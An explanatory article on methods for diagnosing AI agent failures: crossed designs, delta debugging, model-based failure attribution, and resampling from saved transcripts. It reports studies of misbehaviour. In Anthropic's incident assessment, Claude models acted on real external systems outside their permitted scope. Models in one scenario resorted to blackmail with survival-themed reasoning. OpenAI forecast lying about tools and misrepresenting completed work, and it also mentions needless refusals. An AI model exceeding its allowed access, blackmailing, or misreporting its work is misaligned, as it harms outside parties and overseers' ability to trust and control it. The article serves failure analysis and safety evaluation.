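Changing one condition at a time can miss a failure that needs two. Suppose a developer tests an agent with six or 60 tools, in contexts of 20,000 or 150,000 tokens, and uses neutral text to keep the lengths equal. These invented figures are anomalies per 1,000 runs:

| Context length | 6 tools | 60 tools |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 2 | 4 |
| 150,000 tokens | 6 | 30 |

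Compared with the short context and six tools, the longer context adds four anomalies and the larger tool set adds two. If the two conditions caused separate failures, their effects would add up:

2 + 4 + 2 = 8.

If each condition instead multiplied the risk, with length tripling it and tools doubling it, the result would be

2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

The actual figure is 30, so there is an interaction effect: the two conditions together do more harm than their separate effects predict.

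A developer who starts from the short context with six tools, then lengthens the context and adds tools in separate tests, will find only six of the 28 extra anomalies. A developer who starts from the failing set-up will find that shortening the context cuts the rate from 30 to 4, and removing tools cuts it from 30 to 6. Because either fix works, one engineer could blame long contexts and another could blame the number of tools.

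Testing all four combinations is called a crossed, or factorial, design. It needs many runs when failures are rare. With 1,000 runs per combination, the 30 anomalies would clearly exceed the eight expected if the two effects add. Ruling out that the effects multiply would take about 9,000 runs per combination, because that prediction depends on ratios between very small counts.

Even a clear interaction between context length and tool count doesn't show why agents fail. Suppose compaction deletes a note about which of two posting tools to use. A short run never reaches compaction, and an agent with only one posting tool doesn't need the note. The failure would therefore appear only in long runs with large tool sets, even though the fault is in the compaction software. Repeating the long runs with compaction turned off would test this explanation.

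### Published tests that come close

No published study appears to cross context length with tool count in this way. In the review by Albayaydh and colleagues, tool errors and long-context decline form separate clusters. LOCA-bench varied context length but kept each task's tools the same.

Agents can be tested with crossed designs, which try every combination of the factors being studied. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three kinds of tool in an agent that translates mathematics into a formal language. It varied which tools were present, not how many.

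*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) measured the effects of tool count and number of turns separately. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 78.2 with one tool to 62.3 with seven, and from 82.3 on one-turn tasks to 51.2 on seven-turn tasks. The paper concludes that long tasks are the bigger bottleneck, but adding one tool is not comparable to adding one turn. Measuring the two effects separately also cannot show whether extra tools do more harm in longer tasks.

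*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tests a model on the same question without a tool, with an unnecessary tool, and with that tool after an earlier exchange that used it. It omits the fourth condition of a crossed design, the earlier exchange with no tool available, so the results can't show whether the history does harm by itself or only when the tool is available.

*ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test that varies context and tools separately. It turned steps from solved mathematics problems into tools, then gave models the needed tools plus 5, 10, 20 or 50 distractors, at five levels of similarity. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, so replacing distractors could not explain the effect of adding more. Accuracy fell as problems required more dependent steps, and similar distractors made this decline worse.

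That pattern resembles an interaction, but problems with more steps also differ in other ways, and each added distractor lengthens the context. The newest models' results also provide little evidence about how they choose tools. GPT-5 scored 99.2% both with and without five distractors, but it called a tool on only about one question in 20.

### Shrinking a failing context

When a developer has a context that triggers a failure but no idea which part is responsible, delta debugging can narrow it down. Zeller and Hildebrandt published the method in 2002. According to *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), it was first used on bug reports for the Mozilla browser, which often contained long web pages with only a few relevant lines. Applied to an agent's context, it works as follows:

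1. Split the removable material into two halves and test each half alone.
2. If one half still triggers the failure, discard the other and start again with what remains.
3. If neither does, split the material into smaller parts. Test each part alone, then test everything except that part.
4. Whenever a smaller version still fails, keep it and continue from there.
5. Stop when the parts are single items and removing any one of them prevents the failure.

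The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any single item makes the failure disappear. A smaller set of items might still trigger the failure.

Delta debugging can find a cause that has two parts. Suppose an agent posts to the wrong channel only when its context contains both an old message that names another channel (item 3 of 8) and a second posting tool (item 7). Neither half of the context triggers the failure on its own, so the developer splits the items into pairs. The agent still fails after the developer removes items 1 and 2, then 5 and 6. Removing items 4 and 8 one at a time leaves only 3 and 7.

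Several groups have adapted the method to language models. *DDOR* (2026) uses it to explain needless refusals. One model refused to help write a misleading email for a security training exercise, and the method reduced the request to the words "create misleading". *SkillReducer* (2026) uses it to shorten the descriptions that help a model choose a skill. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to reduce the number of worked examples in a prompt.

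When cutting parts of an agent's context for a test, the developer must keep the user's request in every version and remove each tool result together with the call that produced it. If length might also be causing the failure, the developer should replace the cut text with neutral text.

The test must also check for the original anomaly, not just any failure. *SEDCoT* (2026) warns that a plain pass-or-fail test can shrink an input until it fails for a different reason. For example, if the developer deletes the channel's name while shortening the input, the agent will fail to post to the right channel because it no longer has the name.

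The original method assumes that each version either always fails or never does. If a version fails only some of the time, the developer has to run every version many times and set a threshold for failure. For example, if the full context triggers the anomaly in 30% of runs and harmless versions do so in 2%, the developer could run each version 40 times and count six or more anomalies as a failure. With this rule, the developer would miss a version that still fails 30% of the time in about 0.9% of tests, and would wrongly count a harmless version as a failure in about 0.01%.

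Those errors accumulate over repeated decisions. If 20 versions still fail 30% of the time, the developer has a 16% chance of missing at least one. A version that fails only 15% of the time would also meet the threshold more than half the time, so successive cuts could gradually make the failure less frequent. The developer should compare the final version with the original in fresh runs. For an anomaly that occurs once in 1,000 runs, testing each cut would take thousands of runs, so the method is practical only when the starting context already fails often.

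Some later variants would not solve this problem. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) describes one called ProbDD, which estimates the probability that each part belongs in the final result but does not model random failures.

### Asking a model which step went wrong

It takes fewer resources to give the log of a failed run to a language model and ask where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems, to measure how well this works. Three experts labelled the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. They spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

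GPT-4o did best when it read the log one step at a time, finding the right step 14.2% of the time on average, compared with about 12% for random guessing. When it read the whole log at once, it did worse than random guessing on the short runs. On logs of 93 steps or more, every method scored close to zero.

Newer work has improved on this. *FALAT* (2026) searches the log by following the dependencies between steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models released in 2026 on Who&When. The table shows how often each model found the exact step.

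| Method or model | Short runs (up to 10 steps) | Long runs (up to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 20% | 8% |
| *FALAT* | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |

The best models still choose the wrong step in most long runs. Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues appear to have tested only 28 long runs, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 would be four runs. Results are also hard to compare between papers. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that one rival's score requires naming both the agent and the step, while its own requires only the step.

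The labels are also a problem, because the experts judged from logs what would have happened if a step had been different. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor described in *ReCast* (2026), tests this directly. It was built by inserting an error into each successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known error. However, inserted errors may not resemble natural ones, and if an agent succeeds only some of the time, a run might have failed even without the inserted error.

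Some failures are not caused by any single step. In the invented example, most of the anomalies occur only with both a long context and many tools, neither of which is a step. *RecordRoute* (2026) lists a newer benchmark, MP-Bench, that covers cases with more than one plausible answer.

Automated attribution is more useful for deciding what to test first. When Zhang and colleagues combined the results for all the long runs, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one responsible for the most failures. A developer could start by changing that agent and measuring whether the failure rate falls.

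### A fix that leaves the cause open

Even a change that greatly reduces failures may not show what caused them. In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 enter 50 hotel receipts into Microsoft's accounting software. The agent had to split each receipt into separate charges until exactly $0.00 remained. They ran the tasks five times with each of three ways of handling old tool calls. The last two columns count failed runs by type.

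| What the agent kept | Tasks completed | Tokens per 50 tasks | Used outdated data | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71.0% | 1,481,000 | 34 | 9 |
| Last five tool calls | 79.0% | 535,000 | 6 | 18 |
| Last five and a summary | 91.6% | 553,000 | 4 | 3 |

Removing old tool calls helped, and adding a summary helped more. A company with the same problem would have good reason to make both changes. But removing the old calls both shortened the context and took out outdated, misleading snapshots of the form. The team did not test replacing those snapshots with neutral text, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from removing them came from the shorter context.

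Errors from outdated data fell from 34 to 6, which seems to show that content was the problem, but context length alone could produce the same errors. A model that uses long contexts poorly might overlook the newest snapshot and act on an older one, and the failure would look the same in the log.

Adding the summary raised the success rate by 12.6 points with only 3% more tokens, so a shorter context can't explain the gain. Lodha and colleagues attribute it to the agent knowing what it had already entered. The fall in early stopping, from 18 runs to three, supports this. They also found that keeping the last ten tool calls without a summary used 53% more tokens than keeping five and completed 80% of the tasks, so that much extra length did no visible harm.

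Changing the software around the agent produced an even larger improvement in the same study. GPT-5 completed only 8% of the tasks when no one answered its questions, because it often stopped to ask for confirmation. Adding a second model to play the user raised this to 71%, with the full history still in the context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not stop to ask and completed 88% without a simulated user. Without these comparisons, GPT-5's low score could have been wrongly attributed to the long tool results.

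To separate length from content, the team could replace the outdated snapshots with neutral text of equal length. A success rate near 79% would suggest that the snapshots' content had lowered performance, while a rate near 71% would suggest that their length had. The agent had 21 tools in every version, so the study did not test whether a large tool set made the long history more harmful. The team could test this by repeating the full-history and shortened versions with only the tools each receipt needs, and neutral text in place of the other tools.

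## Rerunning a recorded failure from a chosen point

A controlled test that starts every run from the beginning is wasteful when the failure appears only late in a long session. If a developer has a full record of one failure, they can restart the agent partway through it instead. This method is called resampling:

1. Restore the context as it was at step t.
2. Let the model continue many times from there, and count the continuations that contain the anomaly.
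3. Repeat from earlier and later steps to find where the anomaly becomes more likely.
4. Restart just after that point, change one piece of evidence in the context, and count again.

Unlike delta debugging, this keeps the history whole apart from one change.

In an invented example, an agent posts to the wrong channel at step 90. The developer reruns it 100 times from each of three earlier steps, and it repeats the mistake 4 times from step 30, 5 times from step 60 and 41 times from step 70. More reruns between steps 60 and 70 trace the increase to step 64, where the agent called a search tool. The error rate is 6% just before the call, 7% just after it and 40% once the tool's result is in the context. That result includes an old message that names another channel. When the developer replaces the message with one of equal length that names no channel, the rate falls back to 6%, so the old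 message caused most of the increase.

If the failure rate had jumped as soon as the model wrote the call, before any result came back, the developer would instead have learned that the model had drawn an unlucky action from a context that usually led to a better one. A rise alone does not show that anything was wrong with the context, because the probability of failure rises to 100% by the end of every failed run, including those that failed by chance.

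Two continuations are not enough for a comparison. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a test file at turn 3 and then fixed a bug. In a rerun from the same turn, it read the documentation instead and failed. According to the paper, one such pair does not establish what caused the difference.

Comparing the reruns step by step doesn't work well either. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's first chosen action and let the agent continue. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of cases, and they were often on quite different pages. Comparing how often each set of runs ends in the anomaly is more useful.

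### What has to be saved

A rerun needs the complete context, including the tool definitions and any hidden reasoning available to the model at the time. If the reasoning is missing, the rerun recreates the Claude Code fault of spring 2026, in which the agent lost its reasoning for the approach it had chosen. The rerun also needs past tool responses word for word, including timeouts and error messages.

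When the agent acts again, files, databases and logins have to be as they were at step t, or the next tool call will return something different. *MiRL* (2026), a training method for agents that work in a command-line terminal, restores this state by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment, because storing a snapshot at every step would take too much space. It keeps the case only if every output matches the original. This check would discard many sessions that read a clock or a live web page.

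Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that a snapshot can look complete but fail to reproduce the live run. They restored 24 saved states in a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no model could add variation. Five copies of each state always behaved the same as one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies differed because the snapshots had not recorded the position of the random-number generator. When the snapshots included it, every copy matched the live run.

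A developer who compared only the copies would have missed this. The final scores were the same in every case, so it is unclear how much such differences matter in practice. An agent that reads each error message and changes its plan in response might be more sensitive to these differences than a fixed program.

### Edited evidence in Anthropic's incident assessment

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models doing security exercises had acted on real outside systems. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic closely examined three of the incidents, which involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an unnamed internal research model. Anthropic was judging its own models, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

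Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from two points, actions 58 and 67, to test an earlier report's suggestion that the models acted because they believed the outside systems were part of a simulation. If so, evidence that the systems were real should have stopped them. For the reruns, Anthropic added signs to the preceding tool outputs that the systems were either real or simulated. From action 67, signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still took actions outside its permitted environment in about 45% of reruns, roughly the same share as without those signs.

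The model's behaviour stayed the same when its stated belief changed, which is evidence that the belief was not driving the behaviour. But the 88% includes reruns in which the model only hedged, so it may still have been in real doubt in many of them. When one added line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

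Opus 4.7 already described its target as a real company, and adding a record of the company's registration barely changed how often it engaged with the company's system (69% before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct prohibition in a user message cut it to zero. A developer who had tested only the registration record might have concluded that nothing in the context could change the model's behaviour.

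In another test, Anthropic inserted a user message restating which systems were in scope, near points where Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when one turn followed it, and 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Three turns add little to a long history, so the extra length is unlikely to explain the drop. Anthropic suspects that momentum from the model's own activity kept it going. Replacing those turns with neutral text would show whether the activity itself mattered or the reminder only had to be recent.

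### Tool outputs without the preceding context

Anthropic also showed each tool output by itself to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% of actions.

Some of that gap comes from asking the question directly, since the original reasoning did not address it for 27% of actions. Even if all of those counted as recognising a real system, the total would be only 28%. The preceding context therefore seems to have changed how the model read the evidence. But removing the context removes both its length and its content, so this test cannot show which was responsible.

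Another of Anthropic's tests gives a reason to doubt that length was the cause. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. About 88% of answers acknowledged that they might soon after the model committed to its plan, but only about 15% did by action 250. The harness compacted the context twice during the run. The share fell to almost zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second. Both compactions would have shortened the context, so length alone should have moved the answers in the same direction each time. Differences in what the two summaries kept are a more likely cause, but the assessment does not compare the summaries.

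### A decision to stop that looked like luck

The research model stopped by itself near the end of its run, after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns, so this limit is less dependable than it looks from the transcript alone.

The company's name mattered, because the model never backed off when the researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one. But the model usually didn't back off even with the real name, so the recorded decision was unlikely. The model might still have stopped later. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about half of the runs would have ended within 120 actions. But Anthropic points out that successive decisions may be correlated, in which case the model could have continued indefinitely.

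In another set of reruns, the instructions allowed the model to end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible, and this had a much larger effect. When restarted from the point where it found that its assigned target was down, the model always gave up within four turns.

### Runs of 10 to 34 hours

Each run in the incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. This does not show that length caused the behaviour, because there was no matching set of short runs and a longer run gives a model more opportunities to do harm. The timing also varied. Mythos 5 committed to its plan by action 67 of about 1,880, whereas Opus 4.7 found the outside company only after about 1,800 actions.

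Anthropic also recreated the situation from the beginning, in a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Each model generated its own history, so this comparison shows their tendencies better than reruns of an old transcript do. The rates are probably too high, because the automated auditor that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

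### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Resampling can also help predict failures before a model's release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the last reply from recent conversations with a released model and having a candidate model write a new one. Automated graders count how often the new replies contain various kinds of misbehaviour. After the candidate's release, the same graders check real conversations to test the forecast.

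The full study in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The team forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and finalised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. The table shows four of the 20 kinds, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

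| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very good, anticipating a threefold increase. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. According to OpenAI, the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5.

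When the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But overall it did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would produce disallowed content as often as its predecessor. The method's forecast was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on categories that had changed a lot, but a developer does not know in advance which those will be.

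To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The rates should have matched those in real use, but for some categories they were far off, so the rerun environment must have differed from the real one. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Agents are harder to replay because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a second model simulated the tool results. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only versions of network services. A third model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, compared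 with 50% for random guessing.

This is a strong result, but the team had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other for eight rounds, and another model might detect other clues. The main forecasts covered only one reply per conversation, so they could miss a failure that develops over dozens of steps. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

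### Which reasoning steps change the answer

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to individual sentences in a model's reasoning. The researchers used ten hard mathematics problems that a small DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, then restarted the model 100 times at each sentence. Some reruns kept the sentence, while others let the model replace it. The researchers ignored replacements with nearly the same meaning as the original.

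A sentence's importance is the difference between the two sets of final answers, measured as

D(P‖Q) = sum over answers a of P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)],

where P(a) is the share of reruns that reach answer a without the sentence and Q(a) is the share with it. If a sentence lowers the share of correct answers from 80% to 40%, and all the wrong answers are the same, its importance is about 0.33. A sentence that changes nothing scores zero.

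Under resampling, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered most. A cruder test, which interrupted the model and forced it to answer at once, had made the calculations look most important. Resampling suggests that the model would have reached many of those calculations anyway because of an earlier plan. In an agent's log, the step where an error becomes visible may likewise come well after the decision that led to it.

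Removing a sentence once may not remove the idea, because the model can write it again later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. They studied four models in a fictional scenario where a model can resort to blackmail. The models' reasoning often included statements about their own survival, which look like a motive. These statements disappeared after one to four attempts, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, on a measure where a change from 50% to 47% in a yes-or-no outcome scores about 0.002. The statements probably did little to cause the blackmail, and sentences about planning it had more influence.

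Some influences on a model's answer build up gradually. Macar and colleagues gave a model hints towards wrong answers, then put increasingly long portions of the resulting reasoning into prompts without the hints. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually as they added sentences. A developer looking for the step that caused an agent's failure could likewise find that the chance of failure rises gradually over the run, with no single step worth repairing.

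### Edits and tools that look artificial

Models can sometimes tell that someone has edited a transcript. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) edited models' earlier output to include text that contradicted their usual preferences, such as those between independent and blockbuster games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the kind of insertion, and never denied writing its own text. It also often returned to its usual answer without saying that the inserted text wasn't its own. In a resampling test, this could make a real cause of the failure appear to have a weaker effect than it had.

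Trivial clues can affect whether a model disowns text in a transcript. In one set of coding transcripts, the test software had added hidden formatting tags to the model's messages, and removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned the text.

Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences in a model's reasoning had almost no effect on how often it chose blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated from the same point had much larger effects. It is therefore better to change the reasoning by sampling many versions from the model and keeping one that has the meaning required for the test. When the test changes a tool output, a real response from another run is a good substitute.

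A neutral edit helps measure the effect of editing itself. When Anthropic began the research model's reasoning with a neutral sentence, the model backed off in 14% of reruns, up from 5.5% with no edit. With a sentence stating that the situation was real, it backed off in 100% of reruns, far more than inserting text alone could explain.

Simulated tools create a similar problem. Whenever a Claude model took a severely harmful action in a simulated run, its reasoning had correctly treated at least part of the exercise as fake. Anthropic therefore cannot tell how often the newer models would take such actions on a system they believed was real.

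### Histories written by another model

To see what newer models would have done, Anthropic had them take over from the original models just before the harmful actions. The table shows the approximate share of reruns in which the model did not take the harmful action on its next turn.

| Model taking the next turn | Mythos 5 transcript | Research model transcript | Opus 4.7 transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
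| The original model | 23% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Opus 5 looks perfectly safe on one transcript and no better than the original model on another, so a single recorded failure is a poor basis for ranking models. The comparison also favours newer models, because Anthropic chose points where the original models had taken the unsafe action. A newer model might never have reached these points, since it would have made different choices earlier.

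Inherited histories seem to matter less in ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies in its own conversations with its replies in GPT-5.2's conversations, and found that misbehaviour rates differed by at most a factor of 2.5. But each reply was only one turn, and few of those conversations would have resembled a security exercise already hundreds of actions long.

### The cost of long contexts

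Without caching, every rerun processes the recorded history again. Running 100 continuations from each of 20 points, with 150,000 tokens of context at each point, requires processing 300 million tokens, excluding new output. Caching the shared history avoids much of this repeated computation, but each continuation still has to run its own new steps and tool calls.

A developer can use fewer reruns by halving the search range each time. In a run of 1,881 actions, this would find a single sharp rise after testing about 11 points, though it could miss one of several rises. Shorter continuations also take less compute, but Anthropic's ten-action reruns could not show whether the research model would have stopped at the eleventh action.

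Resampling saves the most runs when failures are rare. If an agent makes a mistake in one new run in 1,000 but in 40% of continuations from step 64 of a recorded failure, 100 reruns from that step will produce about 40 examples to study. The reruns don't show how often new runs reach a situation like the one at step 64, so the developer still has to measure that with new runs.
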